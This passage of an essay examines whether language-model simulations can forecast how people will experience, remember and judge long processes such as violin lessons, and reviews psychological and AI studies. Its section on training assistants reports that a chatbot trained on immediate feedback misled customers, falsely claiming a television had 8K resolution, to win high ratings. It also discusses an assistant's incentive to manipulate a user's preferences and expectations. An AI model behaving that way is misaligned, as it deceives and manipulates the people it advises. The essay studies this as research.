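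Some questions about the past, such as "How good were the violin years?", are closer to preferences, while others, such as "What was your average rating?", have a correct answer. The question of which of two cold-water trials caused more discomfort overall also has a correct answer, and most students in the cold-water experiment got it wrong. If the pattern holds, a better model given the students' discomfort ratings would get it right and would therefore be a worse simulation of them. But Bini and colleagues used only six preference questions, none about memory, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested.

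Newer models have a mixed record with other biases. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) replayed 12 published human studies with ten models. They described the simulated participants in four ways, from no description to a full backstory. Statistical tests on the simulated participants led to the same conclusion as the tests on people an estimated 36 to 59 percent of the time. On a second score, which compares effect sizes and gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, the simulations never exceeded 0.29.

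Adding a backstory raised the first score from 52 to 59 percent for GPT-5 Nano but lowered it from 54 to 48 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. More detail about Ruth may therefore make a simulation's biases less like a human's. The 12 studies covered effects such as framing and anchoring but not peaks, endings or duration. Reproducing one bias did not guarantee reproducing another.

### What baseball fans wrote and how they rated the day

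The largest comparison with real people's ratings of a past experience is in *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), which used 9,961 surveys that fans of five Major League Baseball teams completed after games in 2025. Each fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10 and wrote comments. A model then predicted each rating from the comments alone.

With its best instructions, GPT-4.1 matched the fan's rating exactly 39 percent of the time and came within one point 69 percent of the time. Its predictions were 0.83 points too low on average. When it missed by two points or more, it was too low 86 percent of the time. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, then described a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. The fan rated the day 8, and the model predicted 4.

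Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the comments:

| Words in the comments | Predictions within one point |
|---|---|
| Positive only | 86% |
| Positive and negative | 68% |
| Neither | 58% |
| Negative only | 44% |

The model made large errors more often when fans mentioned irritations. It missed by two points or more for 39 percent of the fans who mentioned lines or waiting, compared with 29 percent of those who did not.

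The scale causes part of the bias but isn't the main reason for it. About half the fans gave a 9 or a 10, and a prediction can't be two points above either rating on a scale that stops at 10. But those fans account for only about a fifth of the large misses, and in about 82 percent of the rest, the prediction is too low.

Hong and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that comments and ratings come from different mental processes. People write about incidents that are vivid and easy to describe, such as a long line for food, but their ratings sum up the whole day, including how they feel about it afterwards. In that case, the comments leave out some of the information the model needs. The second is that the model has learned from product and restaurant reviews, in which complaints usually go with low ratings, and so gives complaints too much weight.

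There is some evidence for the second explanation. The best instructions told GPT-4.1 to look for an overall verdict first and not to penalize minor complaints too much. With simpler instructions, its predictions were 0.96 points too low, and the best instructions removed about an eighth of that error. The rest could come from missing information, a bias that the instructions failed to correct, or fans who rate generously because they chose to attend. Hong and colleagues say their data can't fully separate these possibilities.

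Hong and colleagues connect the first explanation with the peak-end rule, but the surveys don't test it. No fan rated the game during play, so nobody knows which moments were the peaks or whether the last inning affected the rating. Hong and colleagues suggest checking whether the game's result and late drama predict how far a fan's rating exceeds the model's prediction. If so, the fans' mood at the end is probably part of the missing information.

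All three authors work for Dimension Labs, whose data platform ran the predictions. They conclude that disagreements between comments and ratings are useful to clients, which favors the company because it sells such analysis. The models they used, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2, are no longer current, although GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 with the same instructions.

Ruth's practice diary could mislead a simulation in the same way. She may write about a snapped string but skip a pleasant, uneventful half hour. A model that read five years of such entries might conclude that she disliked the course. A moment rating next to each entry would reduce the problem, because the model would no longer have to guess her feelings from what she chose to mention.

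### How the record is displayed

Even when a set of ratings is complete, the way it is presented affects how people judge the episode. *Duration Neglect by Numbers—and Its Elimination by Graphs* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) found that people neglected duration when they saw an episode as a list of numbers but not when they saw it as a graph. Extra duration is easier to see as added width in a graph than as a few more digits in a list.

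A language model usually reads a record as text. If it ignores duration in a list of Ruth's ratings, it may be responding as a person reading that list would, which would be poor evidence of how Ruth judges years she lived through. A fair comparison would show people and models the same display and treat people's judgments of it separately from their memories of their own lives.

Models are also sensitive to whether they see items separately or together. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They described the ratings with a curve of the form

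rating = β × amount^ρ

A ρ of 1 means that doubling the money doubles the rating, while a ρ close to 0 means that every amount gets nearly the same rating. For two of the models, ρ was below about 0.2 when each amount had its own prompt, between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models had access to their previous ratings, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the amounts in a single prompt.

Winning £12 gets about 1.6 times the rating of winning £1 when ρ is 0.2, and about 10.6 times when ρ is 0.95.

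Suppose a researcher asks a simulation of Ruth to rate each of her 60 months of lessons in a separate prompt. If feelings about lessons behave like feelings about money, the month of the recital will score barely higher than an ordinary good month, so the ratings will have almost no peak. If the simulation rates all 60 months in one prompt, the recital will stand out. The two methods would then give different peak-end scores for the same person.

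Most of the models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses when they saw each amount separately. In Ruth's case, that could make the worst year of her friend's illness look milder than it was. But the models were rating imagined wins and losses, not memories, and Marks and Vollberg asked for the models' own answers rather than predictions of a particular person's.

### A direct test

None of these experiments gave a simulation a person's moment-by-moment ratings and compared its overall rating with the one the person gave afterwards. Such a test would need records in which the peak, end, average and length vary independently, because in everyday life they tend to rise and fall together.

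The table shows five invented records on Ruth's scale from −5 to +5. Each of the last four differs from the first in one feature. The mixed score uses the same weights as before.

| Record | What changes | Total | Average | Peak-end score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 3, 1, 1, 0 | (starting point) | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0 | Higher peak | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2 | Better end | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
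| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Higher average | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Twice as long | 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |

Only someone who adds up the moments would rate the longest record higher than the first. People who average them and people who follow the peak-end rule would both ignore the record's length, so duration neglect alone can't show that a simulation uses the peak-end rule.

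Participants would have to experience the episodes, since reading about them would test only how people judge a display. A researcher could play each person several series of pleasant and unpleasant sounds, designed to follow patterns like these. Participants would rate each sound as they heard it and later rate the whole series from memory. The analysis would use their actual moment-by-moment ratings, since these wouldn't match the designed patterns exactly.

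The simulation would receive one participant's background and moment ratings, but not the overall ratings. It would then answer the same final question, in the same words. The researcher would fit one equation to the people's answers and another to the simulation's:

R = a + b₁ × mean + b₂ × peak + b₃ × end + b₄ × length

Suppose people judge a past experience by giving its mean, peak and end weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and ignore its length. A model that applies the strict peak-end rule would have weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, while one that calculates the average would have weights of 1, 0 and 0. A successful simulation would have weights close to the human ones, whatever those turn out to be.

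Weak effects take many ratings to detect. With the mixed weights, raising the peak from 3 to 5 adds only 0.3 points to the rating. If ratings typically vary by 1.5 points for other reasons, estimating that effect with a standard error of 0.1 would take roughly 900 ratings. The strict rule's effect is a full point, so about 80 ratings would be enough to detect it just as clearly. These figures assume independent ratings, so a study that collected several from each person would need somewhat more.

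Some variations would help rule out other explanations. The researcher could print the moments in reverse order with their times attached, to separate the end of the episode from the end of the prompt. They could also present the same record as a list, a graph or a set of diary entries. All the data should be new, so that the model can't have seen the results during training.

Matching people's average weights wouldn't show that the simulation can predict a particular person's ratings, because some people may care about endings much more than others. The simulation should therefore have to predict each participant's ratings better than the equation fitted to everybody else's. If it can't, a researcher could forecast remembered value at least as well with the equation's four weights.

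A cheaper first test could use the four-week data from Scharbert and colleagues. The weights would be less precise than those from a laboratory study, but the experiences are more like Ruth's. The test should repeat the original questions word for word, because the wording affected people's answers.

For a process that lasts years, the equation would also need a term for how the person feels about it when they rate it. A researcher could add Ruth's current enjoyment of the violin to the record and see whether the simulated rating shifts with it as much as people's ratings do.

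Before her first lesson, however, Ruth has no moment ratings to put in a prompt. A simulation would have to forecast those ratings and how she will feel about the violin when someone asks, then convert both into a remembered value. If that value turned out to be wrong, the researcher could run the conversion again with the ratings Ruth actually gave. If the result was then right, the error came from the forecast of how the lessons would feel, and the researcher could leave the conversion unchanged.

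## Which evaluation a simulation should forecast

Suppose Ruth has free evenings for only one of her three processes, and before she starts, a simulation correctly predicts every figure in her tables. Forecasting experienced value would favor the easy friendship, forecasting remembered value by the strict peak-end rule would favor the violin course, and forecasting her considered verdict would favor the friend who will fall ill. A more accurate simulation wouldn't help her choose between them, because all three forecasts are already correct.

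Someone therefore has to choose what the simulation should forecast and defend that choice. One could argue for forecasting any one of the three values, or for forecasting all three and letting Ruth weigh them.

### The case for remembered value

1. Ruth's evaluation of a process matters to a forecaster because it affects what she does next.
2. When people's memories differ from how they felt at the time, their memories are the better guide to what they want to do next.
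3. So a simulation should forecast remembered value.

The best-known evidence for the second premise is *What to Do on Spring Break* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003), which followed 41 college students through trips of 4 to 11 days. The students predicted their experience two weeks ahead and again just before they left. During the trip, a handheld device prompted them at seven random times a day to rate five positive and five negative emotions from 0 to 6 and to say how much they were enjoying the break. They rated the break from memory a few days after they returned and again about four weeks after the break. A week after that, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same vacation again, knowing what they now knew.

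The students expected and remembered a better holiday than they reported at the time, by more than 0.6 standard deviations. They also expected and remembered more unpleasant feelings than they reported, by more than half a standard deviation.

The students' wish to repeat the trip was weakly related to their predictions, more strongly to their moment ratings, and most strongly to their memories. When the researchers put all three into one statistical model, only memory predicted the wish directly. The moment ratings were closely related to the memories, so the experience did matter, apparently through what the students remembered. Noise in the moment ratings doesn't explain the result, since their average drew on dozens of reports and was the more reliable measure.

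Still, 41 people is a small sample for a model of this kind, so a weak effect may have gone undetected. The students also gave their last memory ratings only a week before they said whether they would go again, and asking people whether they would repeat a holiday is close to asking how good it was. Wirtz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the desire to repeat the trip without requiring anyone to book another one.

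A study of new couples used an outcome that is harder to dispute, whether they stayed together. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings*, Oishi and Sullivan (2006) had 158 people report their mood online every evening for two weeks. Those with happier days were more likely to be with the same partner six months later, and the database reports that retrospective happiness mediated this effect.

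But a correct forecast that Ruth will repeat something is no evidence that she should. Most students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial with more pain in it. Mitchell led a study of cyclists who remembered a rainy, exhausting tour more fondly than they had described it along the way, and warned in an article by the Association for Psychological Science that rosy memories may help explain why people repeat past mistakes. Memories can also be worse than the experience was. If the quarrel spoils Ruth's memory of the easy friendship, she may avoid the kind of friendship that gave her the most pleasant years in her table.

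*Why don't we learn from poor choices* (Schwarz and Xu, 2011) proposes that people have trouble learning from experience because what they expect, choose and remember agree with one another. Ruth might expect music to be rewarding, take violin lessons for that reason and later remember them as rewarding, without noticing that most evenings were dull. A simulation that reproduced her expectation, choice and memory would seem to provide three pieces of evidence in favor of the violin, although all three could come from one belief about music.

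A defender can reply that memories are also worth having. Mitchell's team concluded that people may take holidays partly because anticipation and recollection last longer than the event. But the pleasure of remembering is also experienced moment by moment, so a total of experienced value over enough years already includes it. The reply therefore supports forecasting experienced value over a longer period.

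The argument is stronger with a more modest conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether Ruth will sign up for a sixth year has good reason to forecast her memory of the first five, provided they don't present the forecast as advice. But it might be better to forecast the decision itself, since her memory is only one of the things that affect it.

### The case for experienced value

1. Ruth will live through every hour of a process, whereas she will remember few of them.
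2. People make systematic errors when they predict how their own lives will feel.
3. A forecast is most useful to a person where it covers what will happen to her and what she can't predict well by herself.
4. So a simulation should forecast experienced value.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, identify two sources of the errors in the second premise. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (the focusing illusion). When Ruth imagines five years with a violin, she thinks about the violin, though for most of that time she will be thinking about work, dinner or her children.

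A simulation that relies on Ruth's expectations will share these errors, so it needs information about how other beginners felt during practice, including those who gave up.

The most awkward objection comes from Kahneman, who did much to make experienced value measurable. In a 2018 newspaper interview, he said that most people weren't interested in happiness as he had defined it, but he had expressed doubts well before then. In an interview quoted in The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness* (2011), he said he used to believe that only experienced happiness matters and that life satisfaction is a fallible estimate of it, but had since concluded that this view was "not tenable". He also said that people are most likely to be happy if they spend a lot of time with those they love, and most likely to be satisfied if they achieve conventional goals such as a high income and a stable marriage.

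He explained his reasons more fully in a 2018 podcast interview, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, on Conversations with Tyler. The host asked why people don't spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman replied that people don't seem to maximize happiness in that sense. He said they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads in completely different directions. This was one reason he had left the field. He added that moments are gone in an instant and memories are all people get to keep. When the host asked which of the two he had maximized in his own life, he said neither.

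He infers what people want from what they do, and that inference is uncertain. Someone who rarely sees her friends may be pursuing a promotion because she values success more than pleasant evenings. But she may also be short of time, or wrong about how much the promotion will please her. In the last case, she needs a better forecast of experienced value, and her behavior isn't evidence that she doesn't care about it.

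In the first of five studies in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness* (Mogilner and Norton, 2018), 1,145 Americans had to choose between happiness they would feel from moment to moment and happiness they would feel when looking back. Each person chose for one period of time.

| Period | Chose happiness felt at the time |
|---|---|
| The next hour | 49% |
| Today | 48% |
| This year | 65% |
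| Their whole life | 79% |

People who chose happiness at the time most often said that one should live in the moment. Those who chose remembered happiness mostly said that memories make them happy or that they wanted lasting happiness.

The period still affected people's choices when the researchers described remembered happiness in other ways. Impatience doesn't explain this effect. People choosing for an hour in the last year of their lives would wait about as long for the memory as people choosing for a whole life, but only 54 percent of them preferred happiness at the time, compared with 78 percent of those choosing for a life.

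These answers count against the idea that people care mainly about memory, but less strongly against what Kahneman said, because feeling happy when you look back is different from being satisfied with yourself. A scientist could look back on a hard career without much pleasure and still be satisfied with what she had done. The participants were also choosing between one-sentence descriptions, and their choices had no consequences for them.

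Five years lies between a year and a lifetime, so perhaps two-thirds to four-fifths of people in Ruth's position would say they want the hours to feel good. That is a guess from two data points, and Ruth might belong to the large minority who would not say this.

### The case for reflectively endorsed value

1. Ruth can correct her memory of the violin by reading her diary, and she can decide that how the hours felt was not what mattered most.
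2. When a person's evaluations conflict, the one she stands by after considering the others has the best claim to be her own view.
3. A forecast made on a person's behalf should use the evaluation with the best claim to be her own view.
4. So a simulation should forecast reflectively endorsed value.

Supporters of the other targets concede some of this. Kahneman and colleagues applied their theory of experienced value only where somebody had first judged that feelings were the right standard. Ruth is the natural person to make that judgment about her own life, and she would make it by reflecting.

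In practice, researchers will have few considered verdicts against which to check a simulation. Ruth can rate a moment in a few seconds, but her considered verdict on the violin takes five years, many records and two interviews, and even then she may not have one.

A language model can produce one immediately, with reasons. It might predict in one run that Ruth stands by the violin because she had wanted to play since childhood, and in another that she regrets it because of the evenings she missed with her children. Both answers would draw on true facts about her and sound thoughtful. Ruth gave conflicting answers about the violin in her two interviews, so even she couldn't have said in advance which prediction was right.

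A target can be the right one even if it is hard to check, but that difficulty limits how much weight anyone should put on a forecast verdict now.

A partial solution is for the simulation to inform Ruth's verdict rather than forecast it. It could estimate the hours and the cost, how practice will feel from year to year, what she will probably be able to play, and how many evenings at home she will give up. Researchers can check each of those estimates. Ruth can reflect on them before her first lesson, although she still won't know how it feels to play well.

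### Three forecasts instead of one

1. The three values answer different questions and can disagree even when every forecast is correct.
2. Nothing in the measurements determines how much each should count.
3. If the measurements don't determine the weights, the person whose life it is should set them.
4. So a simulation should forecast all three separately and let that person weigh them.

This works well as long as Ruth decides. But if an assistant manages her calendar and has one free evening to fill, whoever built it has to turn the three forecasts into one choice.

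Equal weights aren't neutral. In the table below, the best process on each value gets 1, the worst gets 0, and anything in between gets a proportional score. For reflectively endorsed value, the friendship through illness gets 1 and the others get 0, since Ruth couldn't decide between them. The friendship's peak is its most intense year.

| Process | Experienced | Remembered (peak-end) | Endorsed | Equal weights | Endorsed counts double |
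|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin course | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Easy friendship that ends in a quarrel | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Friendship through a friend's long illness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the violin narrowly ranks first, but if the endorsed value counts double, the friendship through illness does. The ranking also depends on the forecaster's theory of memory. Under the milder rule, which gives the average 70 percent of the weight, the easy friendship rises to a remembered score of 0.90 and ranks first with equal weights, at 0.63. The rescaling is also a choice, because it treats the gap between Ruth's best and worst process as equally important on every value.

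Asking Ruth for her weights is better than guessing, but her answer may depend on how the assistant asks. Mogilner and Norton found that most people wanted a life that felt good at the time rather than one that felt good looking back. For the next hour, people were about evenly divided. If an assistant asks Ruth every night for five years what she wants from that night, it may plan years that she would not have chosen as a whole. The calendar she sees might also affect her answer. When students planning a week-long spring break saw the week on a one-month calendar, which made it look long, 77 percent preferred happiness at the time. Among those who saw it on a calendar of the whole year, 60 percent did.

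The assistant could act on its own only when all three forecasts agree, and ask Ruth otherwise. This rule is reasonable, but the assistant would have to ask her every time, because no two of her processes rank in the same order on all three values. Separate forecasts still show that there is a choice to make, which a single score would hide from Ruth inside the program.

### Advising someone whether to begin

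When Ruth asks whether to take up the violin, she will make the decision and live with it, so nobody else needs to weigh experienced, remembered and reflectively endorsed value for her. She should get a separate forecast of each, though some of these forecasts are less certain than others.

The forecast of experienced value should come first, broken down by year and including the chance that she will quit before the good fifth year. She can also test this forecast soonest. If the simulation predicts that the first three months will average −1 and they average −3, she will find out while she can still quit without losing much.

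The forecast of remembered value should include its assumptions, for instance that Ruth will still enjoy playing when somebody asks her to look back. On reflection, she would probably approve of either path once she had taken it, so a prediction that she will be glad is little help. A list of what she is likely to gain and give up would be more useful to her.

A forecast could also influence what it predicts. Wirtz and colleagues found that students who had expected a better holiday tended to remember a better one, even among those who gave similar ratings during the holiday. If expectations work this way over years, telling Ruth that she will remember the lessons fondly could make her do so, even if the lessons felt no better. The finding is a correlation in a small sample, and optimists may both expect and remember good things. But it is a reason to seal some participants' forecasts in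 any trial and compare their memories with those of participants who saw theirs.

### Studying what people prefer

A researcher who simulates a thousand adult beginners has more freedom, because the research question can determine what to forecast. A music school that wants to know how many pupils will return next year should forecast enrollment, perhaps using remembered value to explain it. A health service deciding whether to pay for music lessons for lonely people should forecast how participants will feel from day to day and compare that with how they would feel without lessons.

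Researchers make mistakes when they measure one thing and report another. If simulated beginners say they would take the course again, the researcher has learned something about intentions. To report that the course makes people happy, the researcher would need moment ratings.

Mitrouchev doubts that the difference matters as much as Kahneman's program assumed. He argues that there is still little solid evidence that people's choices depart from what they experience, so economists might have to go back to choices as their standard. If he is right, simulating enrollment would tell the music school roughly what its pupils will enjoy. But a lack of evidence for a difference doesn't establish that choice and experience agree, and Ruth's table shows why that agreement shouldn't be assumed in processes whose worst years come first.

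A researcher asking what people want from a process has to specify the period and the population. In their fifth study, Mogilner and Norton compared 400 people in England and the Netherlands with 348 in China and Japan. The period affected people's choices in the two European countries but had no detectable effect in the two Asian ones. A simulation in which everyone shifted toward experienced happiness as the period grew longer would therefore misrepresent the Asian half of that sample. These results would make a useful test, but they have been public since 2018 and may be in a model's training data, so a researcher would need new periods or new countries.

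### Training an assistant on simulated consequences

The choice of target matters most in training, because an assistant learns to produce whatever earns a high score. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an assistant's replies and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. These people usually judge the replies right after the conversation, before they know how the advice worked out.

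Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the judgment later. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main experiment concerns shopping and works like this:

1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer on three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer has to ask.
2. The customer buys one product or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought really has the resolution they needed.
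4. Knowing the outcome, the customer compares this shop's service with another's.
5. Training moves the chatbot toward the service that the customer preferred.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues describe the difference with a formula for the customer's utility after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the customer does, θ stands for the customer's preferences, r scores each step, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. A customer who judges immediately estimates U from their own beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced, so the chatbot can raise its score by making a bad television sound good. With simulated hindsight, the estimate comes from the world model, which doesn't see the conversation. The world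 model may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot can't raise its score by overselling it.

The researchers scored each purchase on whether it met the customer's requirement and at what price, without asking for anyone's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0, and a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price at which the customer could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

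| Training feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that pleased its customers but usually sold them the wrong product. For example, it claimed that a television had 8K resolution when the product information didn't specify a resolution. Training on feedback given after the outcomes had been simulated corrected most of this, even when the model simulating them was no better than the model being trained.

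The simulated customers in these tests were language models, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, consulted one of two chatbots built on a slightly newer model, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

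| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that mostly didn't. This is the strongest experimental evidence here that the time of the evaluation matters, but it comes from a five-minute task in which people pretended to shop for something they had been told to want.

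The simulated judges have less support. In a separate check, 30 people evaluated each of 10 shopping scenarios, and the language model chose the same shop as the majority in all 10. But a judge that agreed with the majority only 90 percent of the time would still get a perfect score in about a third of such checks (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Agreement with a majority is also weak evidence that the model could stand in for one particular customer.

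People looking back on a purchase can overlook the alternatives. In one failure reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and found that it met the requirement, so they saw no reason to complain. The true utility was 0.81 (770 divided by 950), but only someone who knew about the cheaper model could have noticed the loss. An assistant that recommended the violin to Ruth without mentioning a choir that met at the same time could earn a good rating in the same way. A considered verdict would guard against this better than a memory, because it requires the person to look at the alternatives.

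Liang and colleagues prove that feedback gets exponentially closer to the ideal as the simulated future gets longer. But if each year counts for γ times as much as the one before, their bound implies that what happens after n years could account for up to γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With γ at 0.9, that is 59 percent after five years and 12 percent after twenty. The researchers also acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

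The formula also holds θ, the person's preferences, constant, which is reasonable for a customer who needs a dishwasher. But Ruth's preferences will change over five years of lessons, and an assistant rewarded for her final approval has an incentive to change them in its favor.

Keeping the conversation separate from the outcome is also harder. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about it, but how Ruth's lessons go will depend partly on the assistant's encouragement, and her memory of them may depend on what it led her to expect. If the world model's input excludes the conversations, its forecasts will miss the benefit of good coaching, but including them lets the assistant once again earn reward by raising her expectations.

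A developer can therefore use simulated hindsight with some confidence for advice whose result can be checked, such as whether a teacher accepts adult beginners or whether a rented violin is the right size. For the value of the whole course, forecasts of Ruth's moment-to-moment ratings are the least risky of the three targets, because the ratings she enters on her phone can show within months whether practice feels as the simulation predicted. If a developer rewarded the assistant based on her simulated verdict after five years, nobody could check that verdict until long after the assistant had started giving advice.

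## What counts as validating each kind of forecast

Ruth's phone ratings could show within months of her first lesson that a forecast of how practice would feel was wrong. If her ratings matched the forecast, that would be weak evidence for the simulation, because a guess that matched most beginners' ratings would probably have matched hers too. To validate a forecast, researchers need many people who began the same kind of process, and they have to decide in advance what would count as failure.

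Suppose they recruit 400 adult beginners, including Ruth, and save the simulation's forecasts for all of them before the first lesson. If the true correlation between forecasts and ratings is 0.5, the study's estimate will usually be within about 0.07 of that. With 40 people, the margin would be about 0.23.

The table sets out a possible design. All 400 people stay in the study, including those who give up the violin.

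| Target | Criterion | When people answer | Reliability benchmark | The forecast fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced value | Each learner's average moment rating for each year, with logged hours | At random times while playing, about 60 times a year | Agreement between two random halves of a learner's ratings | It misses by more than the average of earlier learners would, or can't tell whose enjoyment will grow most |
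| Remembered value | One overall rating from memory | Five and a half years after the first lesson | Correlation with a second rating two weeks later | It misses by more than the learner's own forecast |
| Reflectively endorsed value | A verdict reached through a fixed interview procedure, including "no verdict" | In two interviews two weeks apart, after the memory ratings | Agreement between the interviews beyond what chance would produce | Its probabilities are no better than the share of earlier learners who reached each verdict |

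### How repeatable moment ratings are

For *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2008) interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. They used each woman's diary to calculate her positive feelings minus her negative ones, weighted by how long each feeling lasted. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.59 for life satisfaction.

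Those figures limit how well any forecast can score. If each woman's usual level of feeling stays the same and her diaries differ only by chance, perfect forecasts of those levels would correlate with a single diary at √0.64, or 0.8. Forecasts that correlated at 0.7 would therefore be only 0.1 below the maximum.

More diaries raise the ceiling. If r is the correlation between two diaries, the reliability of an average of k diaries is

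r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.64, this gives 0.78 for two diaries and 0.90 for five. But some of the difference between two Thursdays is probably real, since a woman may feel better in one fortnight than in another. If so, the diaries are more accurate than 0.64 suggests.

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* reviews measures including experience sampling, day reconstruction and life-satisfaction questions. It concludes that they generally perform quite well, though questions remain about how people arrive at their answers.

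A study of violin lessons would need its own reliability estimate, because hours with an instrument may vary more than whole days do. The researchers could randomly split each learner's ratings for a year into two halves and check how closely the halves agree. Suppose the learners' true yearly averages typically differ by 1 point and each learner's single ratings vary by 2. The reliability of the yearly average is then 0.94 with 65 violin ratings a year, but 0.71 with ten. With ten ratings, even a perfect forecast of the true averages would correlate with the measured averages at only about 0.85.

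These ratings can't show how Ruth would have felt without the violin, but a large study can estimate the average difference that lessons make. A music school with more applicants than places could admit students by lottery and collect ratings from winners and losers during all their waking hours. Comparing the two groups would test whether lessons improve people's lives on average, and the simulation would have to forecast the difference.

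### A fixed date for remembering

A forecast that Ruth will remember the violin as an 8 is incomplete without a date. The date can matter a lot. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) tracked people's life satisfaction in the German panel survey. In the first year after losing a husband or wife, people's satisfaction was 1.24 points below its earlier level on a scale from 0 to 10. It was 0.48 below in the second year, 0.20 below in the third and almost back to normal in the fourth. A forecast of "half a point lower" would be about right only for the second year.

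Those are ratings of life at the time, but ratings of the past also depend on how people feel when they answer. If researchers didn't set the date for learners' answers in advance, they could find a date on which almost any forecast looked accurate.

People who quit complicate the choice of date. If everyone answers six months after their last lesson, someone who quit after a year answers four years before Ruth does. If everyone answers five and a half years after their first lesson, that person answers four and a half years after quitting, while Ruth answers six months after her last lesson. The second rule is better here because the simulation made all its forecasts before the first lesson, so each forecast covers the same length of time.

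The question must have the same wording for everyone and for the simulation, and it has to come before the interview procedure.

To measure reliability, the researchers could ask a random fifth of the learners again two weeks later. Giving a rating may fix it in a person's mind, so asking only some learners twice also lets the researchers test whether the question itself has an effect, by comparing the two groups later.

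### Verdicts that hold when people answer again

A considered verdict needs a more demanding check, because a person doesn't stand by a verdict that changes from week to week. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change difficult judgments. Participants read about pairs of hypothetical kidney patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and drinks per day, and said who should receive the only available kidney.

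There were up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeated pairs.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other. At these rates, if a person's answers on different occasions are independent, two answers to the same question would agree 68 to 89 percent of the time.

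Slower answers were slightly less stable, even after the researchers adjusted for how hard each person found the pair. People may take longer because they are torn, so this doesn't show that reflection makes answers less stable, but it does mean that a long interview can't guarantee a lasting judgment.

Keswani and colleagues also could not always tell a change of mind from noise. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they cared about. The reasons Ruth gives in each interview would help to separate the two, for example by showing whether she changed her verdict because she remembered the evenings she missed or because she slept badly.

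Shuffling wouldn't stop Ruth from recognizing a question about the violin, so her two verdicts may agree only because she remembers the first one.

Raw agreement can mislead for another reason. Suppose 80 percent of learners say in each interview that they stand by the lessons, and 75 percent give the same verdict both times. That sounds stable, but unrelated answers would agree 68 percent of the time, simply because most people say yes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

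κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. With 90 percent agreement, it would be about 0.69. If κ were close to zero, a simulation would have no stable verdicts to forecast, and the researchers should report that instead of a low accuracy score.

The researchers can score the simulation's probabilities by the squared difference between each one and the outcome, coded as 1 if the learner stands by the lessons and 0 if not. Suppose each learner in a group has an 80 percent chance of standing by them. A forecast of 80 percent for each learner has an expected penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 100 percent has an expected penalty of 0.20. The score therefore favors a forecast that includes the chance that some learners will decide otherwise.

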